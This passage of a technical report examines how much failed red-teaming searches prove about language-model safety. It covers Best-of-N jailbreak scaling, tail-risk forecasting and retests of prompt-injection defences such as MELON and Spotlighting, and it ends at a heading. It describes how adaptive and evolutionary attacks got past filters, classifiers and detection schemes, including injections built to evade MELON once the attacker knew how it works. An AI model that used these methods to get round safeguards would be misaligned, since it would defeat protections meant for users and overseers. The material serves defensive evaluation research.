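Testers can also estimate how many techniques remain unseen with a formula from ecology, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of techniques seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 40 techniques were seen once and 20 twice, the estimate is 40 unseen techniques. A related formula in *Assurance in Software Testing* predicts how fast the search would find them. With these numbers, doubling the run to 4,000 attempts would lower the chance that the next attempt finds a new technique from 2% to about 0.7%.

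None of these estimates covers techniques that the search can't produce. Böhme makes the same point about species surveys, in which a net misses anything smaller than its mesh. The estimates also depend on how finely the tester sorts the attempts. If every prompt counts as its own kind, the estimate is always 100%. If there are only ten broad kinds, probably none will occur exactly once, and the estimate drops to zero, even though 2,000 attempts are too few to support an estimate that low.

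Another error comes from counting linked features as separate kinds, which makes the standard estimate too high. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis*, a 2026 conference paper, examines this problem in software where some pieces of code can run only if others do, so one new input may add several kinds at once. If the 40 techniques seen once came from only ten prompts that each combined four of them, the chance that the next prompt contains something new is closer to 0.5% than 2%.

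Adaptive search makes the method underestimate what further searching will find, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The basic method assumes that the probability of each kind of result stays about the same throughout the run, but many fuzzers, like evolutionary attacks, build on inputs that did something interesting. Ten minutes into the image-library run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements, and the ecologists' formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% five minutes later. It actually reached 83.3%, because it had found a productive input and built on it. Böhme nevertheless found in 2018 that the bias shrank as runs got longer, and considered the estimates reasonably accurate.

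Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimates of residual risk are systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers that learn from feedback. An engineer who relied on those estimates to decide when to stop might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk. The paper introduces estimators that correct for this bias in fuzzing. An evolutionary red-teaming search also learns from feedback, so testers should not treat an uncorrected f₁/n as a safe upper limit.

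### The cost of the next weakness

How much better an attacker with a larger budget will do depends on how quickly new weaknesses become harder to find. Böhme and Falk studied this in *Fuzzing* (2020), using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, the same fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines by roughly the same factor.

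Böhme and Falk give the hypothetical example of a defender who uses 2.5 million machines for a month, a hundred times the usual number, and finds and fixes five new critical bugs. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines should find at most five more. They put the chance that an attacker with only 5 million machines, twice the defender's number, finds one at about 15% or less. That seems too low by their own rule, since five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling. Even so, a defender who has searched hard and fixed everything they found can be fairly safe from an attacker with the same tools and somewhat more computing power.

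In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, successes kept rising in proportion to attempts. This seems to conflict with Böhme and Falk's result, but Böhme and Falk count new bugs, whereas contestants could succeed repeatedly with variants of the same idea because nobody repaired the models between attempts. In both studies, finding a known weakness again takes little effort. If a developer leaves a weakness unrepaired because its own search was slightly too small to find it, an attacker with a slightly larger budget may find it with little extra effort. Language models are also harder to repair than code, since retraining may stop the known prompts from working without removing the weakness behind them.

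### Extending a success curve

If some attempts have worked, a tester can plot the success rate against the number of attempts and extend the curve. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models many randomly altered copies of a harmful request until one worked or the budget ran out. They used 159 requests from HarmBench. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on 41% of requests with up to 100 copies each and 78% with up to 10,000. If N is the number of copies per request, the success rate approximately followed the curve

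$$-\ln(\text{success rate}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

where a sets the starting level and b how fast the rate rises. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a of about 3.2 and b of about 0.28. A curve with those values passes through 62% at 1,000 copies and would reach about 88% at 100,000.

Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 copies and predicting the results for 10,000 copies of text, or 7,200 of images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that turned out to be easy to break. These forecasts extrapolated by a factor of ten or less, whereas going from 2,000 attempts to 1.8 million means extrapolating by a factor of 900.

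The rate rises gradually because requests differ in difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences directly. They give each request its own probability θ that a single attempt works, and assume that the θs follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. An attacker fails N times on a request with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging over all requests gives, for large N,

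$$\text{success rate after } N \text{ attempts} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The larger α is, the faster the remaining requests give way. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose attack A always works on 30% of requests and never on the others, while attack B has a 5% chance on every request at each attempt. With one attempt per request, A's success rate is six times B's. B overtakes A at the seventh attempt and reaches 54% by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt, random text changes did worse than a model trained to write attacks. They had overtaken the model by 15 attempts, and after 1,000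 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the model.

With 100 attempts per request, one method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method. The simpler method assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate, so if the first 100 attempts fail, it predicts that all later attempts will fail too. A tester who takes 0 successes in 100 attempts to mean "safe" makes the same mistake.

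### Why neither curve can start from zero

Both methods need some successes. A tester with none cannot draw the Best-of-N curve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and there are no points to plot. The Beta method returns a useless answer, because the distribution that best fits only failures sets every θ to zero and so predicts no successes at any budget.

Suppose a tester tries 100 requests 20 times each and all 2,000 attempts fail. Here are two possible targets:

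- On the first, every request has a 0.05% chance of giving way at each attempt. The probability of 2,000 failures is 37%.
- On the second, any given request has a 1% chance of being completely unprotected and otherwise never gives way. The probability of 2,000 failures is again 37%.

A tester can't use the data to distinguish between these targets, but an attacker who made 10,000 attempts per request would be expected to succeed on 99% of requests against the first and 1% against the second.

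The tester needs an outside assumption to make a forecast. One option is to measure α on an older model on which attacks sometimes succeeded, and assume that the same value applies to the new model. This would be reasonable if the new safety training had made all requests harder by a similar factor. The forecast could be badly wrong if the training had fixed most requests completely and left a few untouched, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to one set of requests, attacker, target and judge.

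They also assume that the attempts on each request are independent, which is reasonable for random alterations but not for an evolutionary search. A tester could count each full run as one attempt, but would then need many runs per request.

### Forecasting from small probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from each failed attempt. A prompt that draws a refusal may still have a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful reply. A tester with access to the target model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular reply without having to sample it. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt draws the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability.

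Their method collects these probabilities for a few hundred prompts, takes the ten largest, and estimates how the extreme values grow as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, they assume that

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

for large n, with c and k fitted to the data. The curve has the same form as the one for Best-of-N, but it describes the most dangerous prompts instead of the overall success rate. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in a million. The curve then predicts about 0.04% for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000, and 0.3% for the most dangerous in a million. All the tester's prompts may have failed, but the trend is a warning.

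Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast whether Claude models would give information about 19 dangerous substances. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test that sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

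When harmful replies are rare, a tester must sample many complete replies to find one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in 2026, describes how to estimate small probabilities with far fewer samples by using importance sampling. The tester steers a copy of the model towards harmful replies, samples from the copy, and corrects for the steering. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain reply, that reply counts for a thousandth. Steering a model this way generally requires access that outsiders to a closed model don't have.

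The forecasts assume that the attacker's prompts come from the same source as the tester's. Jones and colleagues say they have not studied shifts in that source, and they tested only attackers who do not adapt to the target's replies. An evolutionary attacker does adapt, so the extreme values from a random sample of prompts may be a poor guide to what it could reach through selection. In Jones and colleagues' view, optimising an attack may miss a weakness or find one too rare to matter in practice, while extrapolating from random samples depends on the future resembling the sample.

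They also used their forecasts to plan spending. A red team can write a few prompts with a stronger, more expensive attacker model or many more with a cheap one. The stronger model isn't always the better choice, because the result depends on how fast the most effective prompt from each model improves as more prompts are written. Across 223 combinations of budgets and prices, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Where the true difference was larger than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

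### Time, people and access

Attackers can outnumber almost any test team. The 2025 challenge had nearly 2,000 participants, who averaged about 900 attempts each in a month. A popular model may stay in use much longer and attract many more people, although most of them will be less motivated than people competing for prizes.

Money is probably less of an obstacle for developers than these numbers suggest. The challenge paid out $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per success, and its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hughes and colleagues needed $9 to run their attack on GPT-4o with 100 copies per request, and it succeeded on half of the requests. A large developer can afford to test on this scale, though the prize figure excludes the platform, the judging and the unpaid work of everyone who didn't win.

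Skill is harder to buy. Five participants tied for first place with 924 "unique breaks" each, and there were only 968 combinations of model and behaviour. If each unique break is one such combination, each of these people broke about 95% of them. Having someone this skilled on a test team may matter more than the size of the team.

Developers test a model with the attacks and attacker models available before release, but someone attacking it a year later can also use whatever has appeared since, including other people's discoveries. The organisers of the 2025 challenge selected 4,700 of its attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which had not taken part. One attack per behaviour elicited between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, and ten elicited nearly all of them on most models. Finding these attacks took 1.8 million attempts, but someone who has the collection may need only ten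 per behaviour. Developers can respond by adding defences to a closed model, but they can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Testers also have some advantages over attackers. A developer can inspect the target's internals, use its gradients and token probabilities, and switch off one layer of defence to test the next. It can also use an attacker model that does not refuse. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, so they avoided the retraining that outsiders need.

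Providers can ban attackers but have no reason to ban their own testers. If a provider closes an account after ten suspicious requests on average, an attacker who needs 2,000 attempts needs about 200 accounts. Bans work only as well as the provider's detection, and they don't affect someone who runs a downloaded model.

Testers may also know more than a real attacker about the situation they are attacking. Contestants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would usually have to discover or guess such details. However, the contestants could plant only one piece of text and could not follow up on the agent's reply. More skilled contestants might have done better with the same information, so Dziemian and colleagues overstate their results when they call them an upper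 bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

The rules for success can also differ between two sets of attackers in the same study. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, a human contestant's attack counted only if the agent carried out the injected task and also completed the user's original one, while an automated attack only had to make the agent carry out the injected task. Comparing the raw success rates would therefore understate the human attackers' relative strength.

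One way to combine all these differences is to estimate the number of attacker attempts, k, that one tester attempt is worth. If the tester makes n independent attempts and none works, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/(nk) on the attacker's success rate. For that bound to imply at most 0.05 expected successes in 1.8 million attempts, nk must be at least 108 million. A tester with 2,000 attempts would therefore need a k of at least 54,000.

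Such a large k is hard to believe for most forms of access. Hughes and colleagues combined their method with another attack and cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274, a factor of about 22. Attackers can make the same improvement, and if they do so after the test has ended, k drops by that factor. A red team could estimate k on an older model by giving one group full internal access and another only an outsider's access, then comparing how many attempts each needs to find the same weakness. Safety cases that relate an attacker's success to effort need a ratio like k, which may vary a great deal from one weakness to another.

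## How earlier negative results fared against stronger searches

Estimates like k are hard to make, but there is also a historical record. Researchers have repeatedly used better methods to attack systems that had passed their developers' tests, and most of those systems failed.

### The precedent from image classifiers

The longest record of retested negative results concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. An attacker usually makes one by following the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a wrong label more likely. Many papers have proposed defences and reported that gradient-based attacks failed against them.

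*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence was said to resist an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. This stopped the usual attack, but adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues found ways to approximate the missing gradients and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within each original paper's limits on image changes.

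They also list signs that an attack failed because of its own flaws. One is that an attacker with less access does better than one with more. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient method missed. A third is that an attack allowed to change the image without limit sometimes fails, even though it could replace the whole image. The control run described earlier, against a version of a language model without its safety training, serves the same purpose.

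Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests, and defeated every one. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used well-known tools, so the researchers who proposed the defences could have run them.

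In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Automated attacks can still expose many inflated claims. The same year, Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 defended classifiers. According to Talluri's (2026) summary in *AUTO-ART*, they measured lower robustness than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

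### Twelve language-model defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those results came from replaying known attacks, or from running general-purpose attack programs on small budgets without adapting them to the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work.

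Nasr and colleagues attacked eight defences against prompt injection with the evolutionary search described earlier, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker model and up to 800 queries per case. The search is based on MAP-Elites and keeps several separate populations of injections and a grid whose axes are length and diversity. In each round, it gives the attacker model some of the best past attempts and some random ones. A simpler version with a single population did slightly worse in a few settings, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

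The test cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work with simulated tools. Each of the 80 cases pairs a user's request with an injected task, such as sending an email to a stranger. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the search. It also shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, because a defence can stop attacks by making the agent useless.

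| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Screens text for injections | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
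| PromptGuard | Screens text for injections | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Screens text for injections | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Screens text for injections | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%.

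Nasr and colleagues attacked the other four defences mainly with reinforcement learning, giving the attacker model the methods section of each defence's paper. The attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. It succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the target then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

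The paper's main text reports that fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching worked as little as 1% of the time, while a search worked more than 95% of the time. That gap depends on the underlying model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence. On GPT-5 Mini, it never worked, even with no defence, so testing Spotlighting on that model with the fixed attack would have given a success rate of zero whether or not Spotlighting did anything.

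On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The gap of about 22 cases out of 80 is probably too large to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, which fits their Gemini results better than their GPT-5 Mini results.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. It is unclear how much of that resistance would remain if PIGuard were tuned to interfere less with those tasks.

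The search also failed on a quarter of the cases against an undefended GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget, such as several runs per case, would break most of them. Their runs varied so much that this may well be right, but they didn't test it.

At a glance, none of the attacks that the search found appeared to use a completely new strategy. Familiar kinds of attack broke the defences once a program could adjust the wording to each case and try again.

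### Attackers who know the defence

MELON shows how much an attacker can gain from reading about a defence. It runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise. If both runs call the same tool, MELON flags the call as coming from an injection. The method relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

Without any description of MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. Some of its injections happened to take effect only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues told the attacker model how MELON works, it quickly began designing injections to do this, and the success rate rose to 95%. A tester who didn't describe MELON to the attacker model would have missed about 15 of the 80 cases. Attackers are likely to learn how any widely used defence works, so the 95% figure is the better guide.

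The same study compared the search with more than 500 people, who competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking AgentDojo agents without knowing which ones had a defence. On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the people attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

The comparison favours the human participants, because hundreds of them may have attempted a given scenario, while the search ran only once on each. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a dedicated individual but much worse than a crowd, which fits the earlier point that a few people may know a trick that everyone else has missed. We don't know how the search would have done with hundreds of runs.

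The competition's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. On one scenario, 9.3% of submissions worked against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% worked against the same model with the PromptGuard filter. The filter probably didn't make the agent that much easier to attack. Participants may have reused what they had learned on other challenges, or stronger participants may have made a larger share of the attempts on the defended version.

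### Training a model on the search's findings

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train the model on examples of attacks. The retraining experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues helps explain why such models can pass a test and then fail. The team ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model on 12 of the archives, paired with safe refusals written by a larger Llama model, and kept the other three for testing.

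Before the training, 92% of the 300 test prompts worked, and afterwards 0.3% did. The model had never seen those prompts, so it hadn't just memorised them. But they came from the same search as the training prompts, with the same attacker model, grid and target. The test therefore showed that the model had learned to refuse the kind of prompts that search produced before the training.

The new search that reached 39% used the same method but could look for prompts that the retrained model still answered. A developer who published only the 0.3% figure would have understated the success rate of their own search by a factor of 130.

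The training did lower the attack success rate, and scores on two standard tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that more rounds of searching and retraining would lower the success rate further.

The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues takes this idea much further by creating new attacks on the current version of the classifier throughout training. It is one of the two image defences that Athalye and colleagues did not break. Nasr and colleagues argue that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the training.

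Attacks taken from other models can be just as misleading. Prompts evolved against Mistral 7B worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B, while prompts evolved against Llama 2-chat worked 64% of the time on Mistral. Attacks generally transferred better from a safer model to a less safe one than the other way round. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 12% for the prompts from Mistral and 66% for those from Llama 3-Instruct 8B, so a tester could make GPT-4o look fairly safe or quite unsafe by choosing where the old attacks came from. Attacks can also transfer poorly between related models. Vicuna 7B is built on Llama 2, but prompts evolved against it worked only 3% of the time on Llama 2-chat.

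### Retests in 2026

Not all later studies find such a large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the same twelve defences on two small models, comparing the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

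The target models differ from those in the 2025 study, so it is hard to say why the gap is smaller. The adaptive attacks may have been weaker. Any attack that responds to the defence counts as adaptive, even if it responds badly. A reader who had seen only the newer figures would think much better of these defences.

*RAISED* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection and tries to break it with a published adaptive attack, a program that learns from rewards. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the program had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* says that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves the runs out of its robustness results. By Bayes' rule, they are evidence of robustness if the program had any chance of success, but that chance was probably so small that leaving them out was right.

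Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks taken from Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They take this as a sign that human red teaming may be close to its limit. But these were replays of attacks that people had developed earlier, so the result doesn't show how the same people would do if they attacked the new models from scratch.

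To find out whether prompt injection was solved, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker, made up of teams of agents that test injections in parallel, share notes and look at one another's best attempts. Each team starts with a strategy, which may come from earlier successes. The attacker could still reliably get models to follow injected instructions, including models that had looked robust against the contest's attacks. Every target's resistance dropped significantly when the attacker was more capable.

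The new test differs from the contest in its goals as well as its attacker. In each of its 100 scenarios, the injection tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool, usually a harmless one. For example, an agent that is booking a tutor might be told to record someone's blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model sticks to its user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that fails this test might still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. The researchers also switched off the Gemini protections outside the model.

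Kurakin and colleagues also point out that outside testers have few adaptive attack programs to use, because researchers seldom release them given the risk of misuse. The group knows of only one that others can download and run, and it had a very low success rate even on previous-generation models. Testers who rely on public tools may therefore find almost nothing on a model that a better-equipped attacker can break.

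Classifiers that hold up under long human testing can still fail against an automated attack. More than 3,700 hours of human red teaming produced only one fully successful attack on Anthropic classifiers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack, run from accounts exempt from bans, had defeated the same classifiers.

### Defences that have held up

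Some defences have survived later testing. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training is the best-known case among image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues attacked it and did not disprove its claims, but those claims were modest. The classifier labelled only 47% of images correctly under attack, and the claims covered only one kind of small change to the image.

For language models, the most promising results come from defences that don't rely on a model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking against a language-model agent that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that held checked each reply with ordinary program code before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

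The rule of three would put the leak rate below 0.02% if the attacks had been independent, but they weren't. The task also suits a filter, because a program that looks for a known secret is much easier to write than one that recognises dangerous advice.

Other systems use ordinary code to control what an agent may do. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against a list of permissions. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with a small open-weight model. Fixed attacks worked 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote by hand to get around Progent worked 2.6% of the time.

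This is encouraging but weak evidence. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the fixed attacks, so a success rate of 2.6% means the tailored attack was worse than those. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small-scale data point and say that stronger, optimised attacks still need testing.

CaMeL plans an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. A failed search would have added little there, since we already know from the design that those attacks can't work. But CaMeL suits only some tasks. An agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't plan everything in advance, and we would learn more from searches in cases like that. CaMeL's developers have also shown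 that information can leak from it indirectly.

### How much the record proves

These studies give a rough estimate of P(W | F), the probability that a weakness exists after a search has failed. They don't measure how often the original tests detect a weakness when one exists, because researchers usually don't publish defences that they break themselves, so the record consists almost entirely of defences that passed. The studies therefore don't show that failed searches are nearly worthless.

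Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 study had a serious weakness, so the odds of a defence being weak were 3.5 to 1. If 95% of all the defences people try are weak, the odds before testing are 19 to 1, and a test would have to catch about 82% of weak defences to reduce the odds to 3.5 to 1 among those that pass. If only 80% are weak, the odds start at 4 to 1 and the test would have to catch only about 13%. The same record could therefore come from fairly good tests of mostly weak defences or from very poor tests of somewhat better ones. The flaws that Tramèr and colleagues found in the original tests suggest that poor testing was a large part of the problem, at least for the defences they studied.

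The results also depend on which defences each study chose. Athalye and colleagues had little room to pick easy targets, because they covered every defence of a certain kind at one conference except those with mathematical proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported every result. Nasr and colleagues also wanted a range of techniques, but they left out the systems that their attack was least likely to beat. Their success rate of twelve out of twelve is therefore too pessimistic as an estimate for language-model defences in general. Most of the defences in all three studies were academic proposals, which may have had far less testing than a large company's main product.

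The studies are also stronger evidence that attacks exist than that ordinary attackers can find them. Nasr and colleagues say they did not aim to measure how hard any defence is to break, but their query counts suggest that it was often easy. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. However, their attacker could see how the agent responded to each attempt and, for the screening defences, the detector's confidence score. Someone who hides an instruction in an email to a stranger usually sees neither. Nasr and colleagues still recommend using detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors stop some less skilled attackers.

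## How developers have reported failed searches

Large developers also test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities and safety tests. In several cards from 2026, developers report searches that found few attacks or none.

Developers use failed searches to show that a new version resists attacks better than the last one, to check that a fix has worked, and to argue that a product is safe enough to release. A low attack success rate can be good evidence for one of these conclusions and poor evidence for another.

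### The searches in the 2026 documents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September. OpenAI's July post *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the attacker model that OpenAI uses for many of its tests.

The table lists the main automated searches in these documents, along with one test by human attackers and two replays of stored attacks. "Safeguards" are protections outside the model, such as classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. The injection results for Opus 5 are for the version that reasons before it answers.

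| Test | Attacker | Feedback to the attacker | Attempts per goal | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, cyberattack tasks (Anthropic) | Unnamed model without refusal training | Replies and notice of blocks | 400 calls | On | "Very low" success rate; no number in the text |
| Opus 5, cyberattack tasks (Gray Swan) | Unnamed automated attacker | Not stated | 150 | On | No task completed |
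| Opus 5, injections in coding | Shade, tuned on earlier models | Not stated | 200 | Off / on | 13 / 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, injections in computer use | Shade, tuned on the test cases | Not stated | 200 | Off / on | 1 / 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 5, injections in a browser | Professional red teamers | Not stated | 10 | Off / on | 11 / 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5, stored injections | 1,130 attacks from a contest | None | 15 | Off | 2.0% chance of a success |
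| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injections | GPT-Red | Replies | Not stated | Not stated | 0.05% of attempts |
| Astra, indirect injections | GPT-Red | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0.21% of attempts |
| Astra, jailbreaks in conversation | Unnamed models, not used in training | Replies | Several budgets | Off | Better than earlier models; no number in the text |
| Astra, stored injections | 1,810 attacks from contests | None | 15 | On | 8.5% chance of a success |

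Shade is a commercial attack tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Neither company describes an archive of attack types or reports coverage for any of these searches, so readers can't tell which kinds of attack the searches included.

### Comparing versions

Automated searches are better suited than human testers to comparing one model version with the next. A program can attack every release on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. Human testers can't repeat a test exactly, because they remember what worked on the last model and get better with practice. OpenAI adds that exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, which limits how quickly they find new weaknesses.

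Anthropic also argues that its injection tests are harsher than real-world conditions. The attacker practises on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection by trying repeatedly. This difference matters less for a comparison between two models than for an absolute claim about one, because both models face the same test conditions.

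On coding scenarios without safeguards, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its attempts against Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, and 0.56% against Opus 5. A drop this large over 8,000 attempts per model is unlikely to be luck. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked fell much less, from 23 of 40 to 13. The success rate per attempt is more relevant to someone who encounters a single stray injection, while the number of scenarios broken is more relevant when an attacker can try 200 times at one target.

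Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee an equal test, either. Anthropic says Gray Swan tuned the coding attacker on "a previous set of models" before using it on the latest ones. Anthropic doesn't list the models in that set, but if Opus 4.8 was among them, the attacks were designed for it and not for Opus 5. Attacks developed against other models can make a target look far stronger than a fresh search would, as with the prompts that Rainbow Teaming evolved against Mistral 7B. In the computer-use test, where a model operates a graphical interface, the attacker trained directly on the test cases and the success rate dropped by a similar amount, from 7.14% to 0.54%. The coding result is therefore less likely to be only an effect of old attacks, although it isn't clear which model the attacker trained against in the computer-use test.

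Small differences between recent models' results mean very little. Mythos 5 failed in 8 coding scenarios without probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions, and in 11 with them. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker. The number of successful attempts hardly changed (about 36 without probes and 33 with them), and chance probably spread them over more scenarios.

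Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying injections from Gray Swan's contests. Anthropic estimated a 20.0% chance that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed, while OpenAI estimated 27.0%. OpenAI used attacks from two rounds of contests and Anthropic from one, and they may also have tested different versions of the model or different safeguards. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5.

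Press reports differ on what the attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 measure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, and attributes them to a general Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives the same three numbers as results for coding environments.

Comparing versions also stops being useful once they all pass. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two of its own tests for the same reason. Astra already resists 99.99% of OpenAI's direct injections, so that test will show little about the next model.

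### Checking whether a fix worked

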